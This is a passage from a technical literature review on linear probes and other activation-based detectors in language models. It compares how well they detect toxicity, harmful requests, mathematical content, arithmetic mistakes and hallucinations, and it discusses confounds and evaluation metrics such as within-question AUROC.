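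The tweets show how hard the labels are to learn. The hateful examples include "Worship of dictator trump" and a demand, with a swear word, for ten good reasons to vote for him. Many readers would call these rude or partisan rather than hateful. Ponde and colleagues note that weak separation doesn't make classification impossible, and that they may have missed structure in other layers by using only the final one.

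*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method for finding a single axis in a model's activations worked well for sentiment but failed on toxicity. The method starts from nine short stories, each about a different emotion, and 50 paraphrases of each story. The researchers average the last token's activation over each story's paraphrases, at layer 35 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and take the direction along which the nine averages vary most. This axis distinguished positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, without using any labelled reviews. A toxicity axis built in the same way, from stories generated by Qwen, reached only 0.59 on Jigsaw comments.

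Radwan and colleagues suggest that toxicity may need more than one direction, or that a model trained to be harmless writes toxic stories that are too mild to represent real abuse. In either case, the axis could fail even if the activations contain plenty of information about toxicity. An ordinary probe trained on the same Jigsaw activations would test whether they do. The axis succeeded on sentiment, but that doesn't mean sentiment lies along one line. When the researchers removed the axis and retrained a probe on film reviews, the AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907.

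They describe toxicity as the one substantive failure among many concepts, since axes for 17 of 20 others scored at least 0.95. But those 20 were tested on more stories of the kind used to build them, which is much easier than applying an axis built from generated stories to real comments. An axis for arousal, meaning how intense an emotion is, also did poorly on ordinary text.

### Trained and fixed directions on the same texts

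Running several methods on the same texts is the best way to find out whether the method explains these failures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniSteer* with ToxiGen, whose toxic statements are mostly implicit. They fitted every method on data about harmful and harmless text from outside ToxiGen. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
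| Difference of means (CAA) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Main direction of variation (RepE) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Learned low-rank edit (LoReFT) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Learned model of activations (UniSteer) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The UniSteer model learns which activations match which descriptions. To classify a text, it partly scrambles the text's activation and reconstructs it twice, once under a toxic label and once under a non-toxic one. It then picks the label that gives the smaller reconstruction error.

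On Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity ranges from undetectable (0.46) to well separated (0.92) depending on the method, so differences in method could explain much of the disagreement between studies. The learned methods also detect implicit toxicity, which has no rude words to signal it, even in a model with a billion parameters. Their scores don't show that implicit toxicity is as easy to detect as open abuse. Showing that would require comparing both kinds with the same probe and equally difficult harmless texts.

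*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) breaks a similar difference in performance into steps. A detector called Latent Guard, which compares activations with the difference of means and averages over all layers, had an AUROC of 0.65. Using the difference of means at one well-chosen layer raised it to 0.741, and learning the direction from 2,000 examples raised it to 0.806. Choosing the layer therefore improved the AUROC slightly more than learning the direction did.

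Training a probe helps only if the examples are hard enough. With 100 examples per class, every strength of penalty on the probe's weights gave an AUROC of about 1 in cross-validation, so there was no basis for choosing between them. Choosing the strongest penalty made the trained probe almost identical to the difference of means, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. This is because a strong penalty keeps all the weights tiny, so every predicted probability stays near one half and each example contributes equally to the weights. Those contributions add up to the difference of means.

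### Harmless requests on the same topic

Better training can't remove every difficulty. For example, a criminal may want to deploy the same malware that a security team has to analyse. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests this kind of case with pairs of requests on the same topic with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless.

For comparison, the study tested its trained probes on 320 harmful requests from AdvBench and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. Because the two classes came from different datasets, a probe could separate them partly by style. On the matched pairs, harmful requests could score above their harmless partners while the scores of the two classes still overlapped.

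For example, suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 7, while a harmful request about rat poison scores 5 and its partner scores 3. The probe scores the harmful request higher in both pairs. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about poison also blocks the harmless one about malware, and the AUROC over all four requests is only 0.75. The probe's score reflects both harm and how dangerous the topic is, and a single threshold can't separate the two.

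Testing probes on matched negatives, harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, reveals a weakness that a comparison between abuse and ordinary conversation would hide. The probes that had beaten the text-only classifier on XSTest were also tested on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and at the default threshold they would have blocked roughly a third of the harmless prompts. In some cases, whether a request is harmful depends on a fact that isn't in the text. Two people can send the same request to analyse malware when only one of them has permission to work on the infected system, and the model's activations will be the same for both.

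## Studies of mathematical content and mathematical errors

Whether a text contains mathematics doesn't depend on who sent it or why, so mathematical content should be easier to detect than toxicity. The little direct evidence available suggests that it is. Detecting whether the mathematics is correct is much harder.

### Telling equations from ordinary language

To find out whether models represent arithmetic separately from language, Kisako and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The language class had 700 texts: 500 ordinary texts in five languages and 200 questions with numerical answers. The arithmetic class had 100 equations in symbols and 200 in words, such as "three times one minus two equals?". Like Lee and colleagues, they tested on each fifth of the data in turn after training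 on the rest. Classifiers using the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B were 100% accurate at every layer after the embedding. Always answering "language" would have been 70% accurate.

They also measured the distance between the classes with the *generalised discrimination value* (GDV). The calculation first rescales every dimension to a standard deviation of ½. For two classes in D dimensions,

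GDV = (1/√D) [½(d₁ + d₂) − d₁₂],

where d₁ and d₂ are the average distances within each class and d₁₂ is the average distance between members of different classes. The GDV is 0 if the classes overlap completely and −1 if two classes of equal size have each shrunk to a single point. It was negative for most pairs of datasets at most layers.

Like the silhouette score, the GDV uses distances across all dimensions, so it can miss a difference confined to a few of them. The GDV would be about −0.0001 in the earlier example, where one dimension out of 4,000 allows 93% accuracy. A clearly negative GDV therefore means that the two kinds of text differ in many dimensions, as expected if they share little vocabulary.

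Kisako and colleagues argue that differences in tokens can't explain the separation, because it didn't appear in the embedding layer. But most of their texts end with a question mark, and the embedding of a final question mark or full stop contains no information about the text before it. One layer later, attention has mixed in information from the earlier tokens, and a few digits or operators could be enough for the classifier.

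Spelling out the equations removes the digits but leaves words such as "times" and "equals". Judging by the examples, a filter that flags "=", "equals" and the Chinese equivalent would separate the two classes perfectly or almost perfectly. The classifiers were also 100% accurate at telling ordinary texts from number questions, and symbolic equations from spelled-out ones, so perfect separation isn't unique to arithmetic. Even texts with shuffled words stayed far from the equations, so the separation doesn't depend on sentences making sense.

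Still, the classifier did not simply detect equals signs, since it labelled "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?" as language, as it did the school word problems. Kisako and colleagues conclude that models have many arithmetic regions for different formats, and no universal one. A simpler explanation is that each training text was either all equation or all language. Many boundaries would separate those two groups perfectly, and a mixed text could fall on either side depending on which boundary the classifier learned.

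A text-only classifier trained on the same splits would show how much the activations add. If it also reached 100%, the test would need harder examples, in which mathematical and non-mathematical texts share vocabulary. The word problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white could end with "How many bolts in total does it take?" or with "Which two colours does it use?". Only the first question requires a calculation. Similarly, "12/4" can be a division or a date. A probe that separated new pairs like these would be detecting something closer to mathematics than to mathematical notation.

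Statistical correction can't replace such examples. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* tried to remove the effects of dataset, number of answer options and response length from the activations, and accuracy on the three reasoning tasks fell from 100% to about 33.5%, which is chance. But each task came from a single dataset, so removing the effect of the dataset also made the class means equal, which guarantees this drop. The same thing happened when Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means.

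### Right and wrong answers with identical wording

Testing whether activations reveal wrong mathematics requires right and wrong answers that differ only in the number. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* Every response follows a template such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." To make a false answer, the researchers added or subtracted a random amount.

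| Domain | Questions | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication of numbers from 40 to 59 | 400 | 1–9 | 10–99 | 100–999 |
| Years of historical events | 70 | 1–5 | 6–20 | 21–50 |
| How often a word occurs in a list | 80 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This design avoids the stylistic cues that make HaluEval easy, but it still tests written answers rather than a model's own. Yeats and colleagues fed the responses to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and treated its activations as a reasonable substitute for those of natural hallucinations. The pilot by Lee, Seo and Lim gives reason to doubt this, because a direction from written answers failed on a model's own answers.

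They trained no probe. Instead, they computed statistics that describe how the activations of all m tokens in a text are arranged at one layer. The first step is to take the dot product of every pair of token vectors, which gives an m × m table called the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ describe how much the vectors extend in each of m perpendicular directions. The *hidden score* is

HS = (1/m) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

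and the *matrix entropy* is

ME = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, with qᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

The hidden score is high when the vectors are long and point in different directions. Matrix entropy depends only on how evenly the vectors spread over the directions, not on their overall length. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have eigenvalues of 1 and 1, a hidden score of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. If the angle shrinks to 60 degrees, the eigenvalues become 1.5 and 0.5, the hidden score falls to −0.14 and the entropy falls to 0.56. Doubling both lengths adds 1.39 to the hidden score and leaves the entropy unchanged. A third statistic, the *attention score*, averages the logarithm of the share of attention that each token gives to itself. For all three, a higher value counts as a sign of hallucination.

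The table gives the AUROC for small errors, then for large ones.

| Domain | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.82, 0.92 | 0.71, 0.86 |
| History | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.52, 0.53 | 0.58, 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.60 |

Each figure comes from the best of 32 layers, chosen on the same answers, so scores such as 0.53 could easily be chance. But wrong products were clearly easier to detect than wrong dates. One possible reason is that an error of 1 to 9 always changes the last digit, and the last digit of 46 × 53 follows from 6 × 3 alone. Llama could therefore detect the mismatch without doing the whole multiplication, whereas to detect a wrong date it would need to have learned the correct year. Yeats and colleagues don't report how often Llama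 answers these questions correctly by itself, which would help test this explanation.

The drop when the domains are combined has a simple cause. The statistics differ more between domains than between right and wrong answers, so comparing a wrong answer from one domain with a right answer from another mostly compares the domains. Suppose there are k domains of equal size, each with the same share of wrong answers, and their scores don't overlap at all. Only one comparison in k is then within a domain, and the others average out to 0.5. If A is the average AUROC within the domains,

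pooled AUROC = (A + (k − 1)/2) / k.

For the hidden score on large errors, A is 0.71, so the formula gives 0.57, the same value Yeats and colleagues measured. The formula also matches the measured value for matrix entropy, 0.56, and gives 0.58 for the attention score, which they measured at 0.60. The detectors evidently worked as well as before within each domain, but failed because a single threshold can't suit all three domains.

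### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Yeats and colleagues fixed this by scoring each answer relative to slightly different answers to the same question. They made six copies of the response, changed the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and computed

f\* = (f − μ) / σ,

where f is the statistic for the original response and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the six copies. On small errors in all three domains together, the AUROC rose to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score.

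For example, suppose the right answer to a question scores 0 and every wrong answer scores about 1. A right answer lies far below its six neighbours. If the response is off by 1, one of the neighbours is the right answer, so μ is 0.83, σ is 0.37 and f\* is +0.45. The method therefore works partly by scoring the right answer itself. In the counting questions with small errors, a wrong response always has the right answer among its six neighbours, because every error is exactly 1.

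The result also means that the activations must have contained information about wrong counts, which differences between questions had hidden in the low counting scores. If right and wrong counts had remained indistinguishable, the pooled AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.94, even with perfect detection in the other two domains. One such difference is list length, which ranges from 3 to 12 words and may affect the hidden score.

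The method needs six extra runs of the model, and a person or a program has to find the answer in the text and supply plausible alternatives. This is easy when the answer is a number, but a question about who wrote a novel would require a list of other novelists, and the score would depend on which novelists were listed.

### Predicting errors in a model's own calculations

When a model makes its own mistakes in single sums, probes detect them very well. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as "327+471", chosen so that it got half of them wrong. Probes then predicted the first digit of the result from the activation x just before the model wrote its answer. A linear regression, which assumes that the digits lie in order along a line, did badly. A circular probe did much better:

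θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), predicted digit = 10θ / 2π.

One type of probe projects the activation onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit, like a clock face with ten marks. In the last layers, these probes predicted the digit Gemma was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and they predicted the correct digit about as accurately. An error detector can therefore check whether the two predictions agree. Most detectors were over 90% accurate.

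The correct sum that probes recover seems to come at least partly from Gemma's own calculation, even when Gemma doesn't write it. Probes could recover the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88–100% accuracy, but could not recover the correct sum until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have recovered the sum as soon as the digits were available. On addition steps within GSM8K problems, the detectors were 80–90% accurate.

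In a longer solution, the mistake could be anywhere, so there is no single equals sign to check. Some researchers avoid this problem by predicting success from the question alone. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's mean activations on trivia questions it later answered correctly and on those it got wrong. Across six models, this direction predicted success with an AUROC of 0.78–0.86 on simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but only 0.50–0.60 on GSM8K.

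They suggest that factual and arithmetical correctness may have different directions, but that doesn't fit the good results on simple arithmetic. The important difference may instead be between answering in one step and in several. A direction trained on GSM8K itself was 65–67% accurate, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so GSM8K questions do contain some signal. The labels are also unusual, because even Llama 3.3 70B solved only 36% of the problems, far fewer than a model like it normally solves when it writes out its working.

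Before a model starts writing its answer, a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to fail on the question, and the question's wording alone gives some indication of this. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with BERT, which received only the text. Across two models and three collections of maths problems, the probe was 60–76% accurate and BERT 54–69%. The probe was more accurate every time, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points, and the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. Letting the probe use the whole solution often did little to improve its accuracy. On olympiad problems with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% at the end of the solution.

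### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, often reach an answer, express doubt about it and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split these chains wherever a new attempt began and used Gemini to judge whether each intermediate answer was correct. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, their probe predicted whether an intermediate answer was right with an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On logic puzzles it scored 0.67. With one larger model, the probe exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

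Accuracy is less impressive than AUROC here because most intermediate answers are correct. On MATH, the Llama probe was 80% accurate, but about 77% of the intermediate answers in its training data were correct. Even so, stopping the reasoning once the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer exceeded 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and reduced the share of problems solved only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

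Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether they are right, but they don't compare their probe with a text-only classifier. A more recent paper, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this comparison matters. The researchers ran two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics, and their probe scored 0.81 for both. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks or revises its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for saying that it used information in the activations.

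They also tested which kinds of failure the probe catches. They had the model continue wrong solutions several times from various points and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other solutions, the model could still reach the right answer from every point tested. Others were going well until a particular step, after which almost no continuation succeeded. A solution with a fatal sign error would belong to this last group, where a detector would be most useful. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions in this group at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of those that could have been corrected from every point tested.

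No single probe found the fatal step better than a rule that ignores the content and always guesses a point late in the solution. The median fatal step came 70–75% of the way through. The labels are noisy, since each is based on only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and the average of five probes did beat the rule in one of two versions. So the activations may contain more information about where errors occur than these probes could extract.

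To rule out difficulty as an explanation, a test has to compare right and wrong solutions to the same question, as Yuan and colleagues did with word problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison with Ouro, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. On synthetic logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens, before the model had stated any answer, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from only 73 pairs, and a language model fine-tuned on the visible text did about as well. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

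### Complete solutions and correct solutions

A solution can also be wrong because it never reaches an answer. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* that unfinished solutions could explain most of an apparent difference between good and bad reasoning. They took 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward during a model's training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384 features.

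The silhouette score was 0.005 with all the features, and rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only those that individually separated the classes and projected them into a low-dimensional map. A high score was almost inevitable because they chose features that separated the classes and then measured the separation on the same solutions. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text reached only 0.02 after a similar selection.

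A classifier based only on words and phrases distinguished good solutions from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Among the good solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, so a rule that checks only for the box would score 0.65. Adding length and whether the solution closes its reasoning section raised this to 0.70, though the score varied widely between test splits. The score of 0.79 is therefore not evidence that the activations contain information about the quality of the reasoning, although these results don't rule that out.

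Limits on solution length can create the same problem. When Kirin allowed 224 tokens per GSM8K solution, 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions with a readable answer were correct. Many of the solutions marked wrong at 224 tokens had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels could succeed by predicting which solutions would be long. Afzal and colleagues capped solutions at 512 tokens, and some reached the cap, so part of the signal they found may also come from length.

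Yeats and colleagues also cut some responses short, which allows a direct comparison between detecting unfinished responses and detecting errors. On multiplication, the hidden score detected the most severely shortened responses with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for large errors. If a dataset contains both unfinished and incorrect solutions, a detector can score well while missing many of the incorrect ones. A program can check for a final answer without activations, so a fair test of a correctness probe uses only finished solutions.

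### Why topic is easier to detect than correctness

Almost every line in a page of algebra indicates that the text is mathematics. If a probe misses one cue, hundreds of others remain, and averaging over tokens strengthens the signal. But a mathematical error may affect only a single digit, so averaging dilutes the signal from that error.

Correctness also depends on a relation between parts of the text. The number 2438 is the correct answer to "46 × 53" but not to "46 × 54", so neither the number nor the question alone shows whether the answer is correct. A linear probe can detect the error only if the model has already combined the two, for example by computing the product and comparing it with the written answer. Detecting mathematical content does not require this step, which is why the equations were separable after one layer, while the correct sum in Gemma became readable only near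 the last layer.

Retaining the information that a text is mathematical also improves the model's prediction of nearly every later token, while retaining the information that a line contains a mistake helps only if the mistake affects what comes next.

However, part of the difference comes from the tests. Researchers have tested detectors of mathematical content by comparing equations with questions about hydrogen, but detectors of mathematical errors by comparing right answers with wrong ones that differ by a single digit. Content detectors would probably score lower on matched pairs, such as the two questions about the robe, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

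## Studies of errors that models make in their own answers

The answers a model generates in these studies come without labels, so someone has to determine which are wrong and, in a long answer, where the mistake is.

### Labelling free answers

The easiest method is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it passes a threshold of 0.7 on ROUGE-L or 0.5 on BLEURT. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEURT is a trained model that scores similarity of meaning.

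In its usual form, ROUGE-L is an F1 score over the shared words. If the reference is "Treaty of Paris in 1783" and the model writes "Treaty of Paris in 1763", four of the five words match, so the score is 0.8 and the wrong answer counts as correct. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the score is only 0.29, so the label depends on BLEURT.

A string match would accept the sentence about Canberra, but it can reject a correct answer that isn't on the list, as with "the Bard". *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) mentions a dataset that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. These labelling mistakes are more common for some kinds of question than others, so a probe can score better by recognising the kind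 of question.

Other researchers use a second language model to judge the answers. *DRIFT* (2026) gives GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) first tries a string match on trivia questions and sends only the unmatched answers to a judge. The judge can then accept correct answers with unusual wording, but a wrong answer such as "Sydney, not Canberra" would never reach it, because the answer contains "Canberra" and so passes the string match.

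Long answers have no single reference to check against, so Obeso and colleagues had Claude check them with web searches. They counted an entity (a name, date or citation) as a hallucination if Claude found no support for it or too little information to judge. To measure how often these labels are wrong, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

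The earlier formula for random label errors assumed that they are equally common in both classes. If they aren't, but are still unrelated to the probe's scores, it becomes

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)(A − 0.5),

where A is again the AUROC with correct labels, p₁ is the share of flagged entities that really are wrong, and p₀ is the share of unflagged entities that are wrong. With 500 wrong and 500 correct entities, Claude would flag about 403 of the wrong ones and 79 of the correct ones. That makes p₁ = 403/482 = 0.84 and p₀ = 97/518 = 0.19, so a perfect probe would score 0.82.

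Yet the best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained scored 0.90. This may be because Claude labels real answers more accurately than planted errors, which can be subtle, or because its mistakes coincide with the probe's. For example, if the web has no information about a real but obscure person, Claude will label the name a hallucination, and a probe that gives high scores to obscure names will match that label.

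### Which tokens to read

Most early probes used the last token of the response or of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal is often stronger at the *exact answer tokens*, the tokens that would change the answer's correctness if they were modified. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

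| Token | Trivia, Mistral | Trivia, Llama | Maths, Mistral | Maths, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The gain ranges from 0.02 for Llama on trivia to 0.18 for Mistral on maths. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer, and rose a little again towards the end. Finding the answer in a free response takes another language model, which adds some computation. The definition is also harder to apply to a biography that contains thirty facts.

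A false name or phrase usually spans several tokens, and the first can be easier to detect than the rest. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with the hallucinated stretches marked. Their main measure was the entropy of the model's prediction for each token, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They didn't use activations. Entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated stretch with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

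This makes sense if the model has many plausible continuations when it begins an invented detail and few once it has begun. After "Birm", the rest of "Birmingham" is nearly certain, whether or not Birmingham is correct. But the comparison group contains all kinds of non-hallucinated tokens, including easily predicted ones such as word endings and short words like "of". The first token of a correct name may also have high entropy. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated and non-hallucinated text by position, but they did not isolate tokens that begin a correct name or date, which would be the fairest test. The first-token score also varied a lot between responses.

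In activations, the signal may come at the end of a phrase. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. If a probe has to give every token of the phrase a high score, it will learn that "born" and "in" are signs of hallucination. Their training loss avoids this by combining two terms,

(1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s).

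CE is the cross-entropy for one example, pᵢ is the probe's probability for token i, and s runs over the labelled phrases. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a phrase and 1 elsewhere. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe at first learns from every token and later needs only one high score in each hallucinated phrase.

The best position for a probe also depends on the model. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, trained a separate probe for each of many combinations of layer and token, using questions about films. In Mistral-7B the best combination was layer 14 and the first token of the response. In the other two models the signal was strongest near the end of the response, in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Probing either of these models at Mistral's best position instead of its own lowered AUROC by about 0.07.

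Their detector, ACT-ViT, treats the whole grid of layers and tokens like an image, in which each activation is a pixel with thousands of colour channels. It first shrinks the grid to a fixed size by keeping the largest values in each region. A linear map for each language model then converts the activations to a common format, and a vision transformer, a network designed for images, detects patterns in them. ACT-ViT outperformed ordinary probes in 15 combinations of model and dataset. But the grids are large, and a 512-token response from a model with 50 layers and 4,096 dimensions takes up about 0.2 gigabytes. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead trains a detector to choose the tokens and classify them at the same time.

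LOTUS, a detector by Sharma and colleagues, discards token positions. For each dimension in nine middle layers, it records the activation's maximum and its 5th and 95th percentiles over the answer's tokens, along with the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. It compresses these statistics to 896 numbers without using the labels, then classifies the answer with a random forest of 200 decision trees. Keeping a rough record of token order never improved the AUROC by more than 0.004. The answers had at most 64 tokens, so this may not hold for essays.

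### Detectors for long answers

Obeso and colleagues built their detector for long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and the like. They trained it on about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long answers: AUROC | Long answers: recall at 10% false alarms | Trivia: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |
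| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |

*Semantic entropy* measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all of them agree and 0.69 if five are 1912 and five are 1915. Obeso and colleagues adapted the method to long text.

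The best result, an AUROC of 0.90, comes from a probe used with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers and so changes the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect. LoRA can also change what the model writes, but in Llama-3.1-8B a penalty on such changes kept them very small, and the AUROC was still 0.89. The plain linear probe leaves the model unchanged and still does far better than semantic entropy on long answers. Its advantage is less consistent on trivia, where token entropy scored 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B and the linear probe scored 0.92.

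In an answer with 100 entities, 10 of them invented, even the LoRA probe would flag about 7 invented entities and 9 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA's hard questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They don't consider the method ready for practical use.

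It also mainly targets invented things, but an error can be a false connection between real ones, as in "Marie Curie discovered penicillin". The labels sometimes cover such errors by marking a longer phrase, though it isn't clear how reliably.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, score whole claims:

1. The model writes one long answer.
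2. GPT-4o-mini splits it into short claims, such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences."
3. Each claim goes back into a language model as a separate sentence, and the researchers save the activation of its last token, which worked better than the first or second-last.
4. A logistic regression, or a set of decision trees, estimates the probability that the claim is true.

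Training labels come from automatic fact-checkers that search Wikipedia or the web. When the probes were trained on various topics and tested on biographies, the AUROC rose only from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B, a model 135 times as large. The probes still did better than semantic entropy and about as well as the best sampling methods, with as little as a hundredth of the computation. The linear probe above reached 0.87, but this doesn't show that its design is better, because the two studies differ in their labels, the unit of text and how much the test data differed from the training data.

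GPT-4o-mini rewrites the model's claims, and the activations come from a model reading the rewritten versions, as in a written-answer test. That model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer. A detector using Llama 3.1 70B's activations identified Llama 3.1 405B's false claims with an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than one using the larger model's own activations. Mrykhin and Malykh similarly found that the size of the model used for detection mattered more than whether it had written the answers. A high score on a model's own answers is therefore weak evidence that the model had information about its mistake that other models lack, since another model with knowledge of the subject may detect the error just as well.

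### Hard questions and wrong answers

The usual AUROC, which Sharma and colleagues call *pooled* AUROC, compares every wrong answer with every right one, including answers to different questions. This gives an advantage to a probe that only recognises hard questions.

For example, suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the capital of Australia right nine times and wrong once, and it gets the year a village church was built right once and wrong nine times. A probe gives every answer about Australia a score of 0.2 and every answer about the church 0.8. There are ten wrong and ten right answers, so pooled AUROC uses 100 pairs:

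| Wrong answer about | Right answer about | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | Australia | 9 × 9 = 81 | Wrong answer scores higher | 81 |
| Australia | Church | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong answer scores lower | 0 |
| Australia | Australia | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Church | Church | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, although the probe has learned nothing about the answers. *Within-question AUROC* keeps only pairs that share a question:

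(1/N) Σ_q Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[sᵢ > sⱼ].

Here i runs over the wrong answers to question q, j runs over the right ones, and N is the total number of (i, j) pairs. In the example all 18 pairs are ties, so the score is 0.5. Semantic entropy also scores 0.5 on this measure, because it gives every answer to a question the same value. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs, and evenly split questions count most. For a question with ten answers, a five-five split gives 25 pairs and a nine-one split gives 9.

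Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers per question and compared LOTUS and ACT-ViT with *HARP* (2025), a detector that keeps only the part of the final activation with the least influence on the next word. The table gives each method's AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Unlike TruthfulQA, TyDiQA supplies a passage that contains the answer.

| Detector | TruthfulQA: pooled | TruthfulQA: within question | TyDiQA: pooled | TyDiQA: within question |
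|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LOTUS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On TruthfulQA, part of every detector's score comes from recognising hard questions, and this share is largest for HARP. But all three detectors stay well above 0.5, so they also distinguish between answers to the same question. On TyDiQA the two measures nearly agree, perhaps because questions differ less in difficulty when the passage contains the answer.

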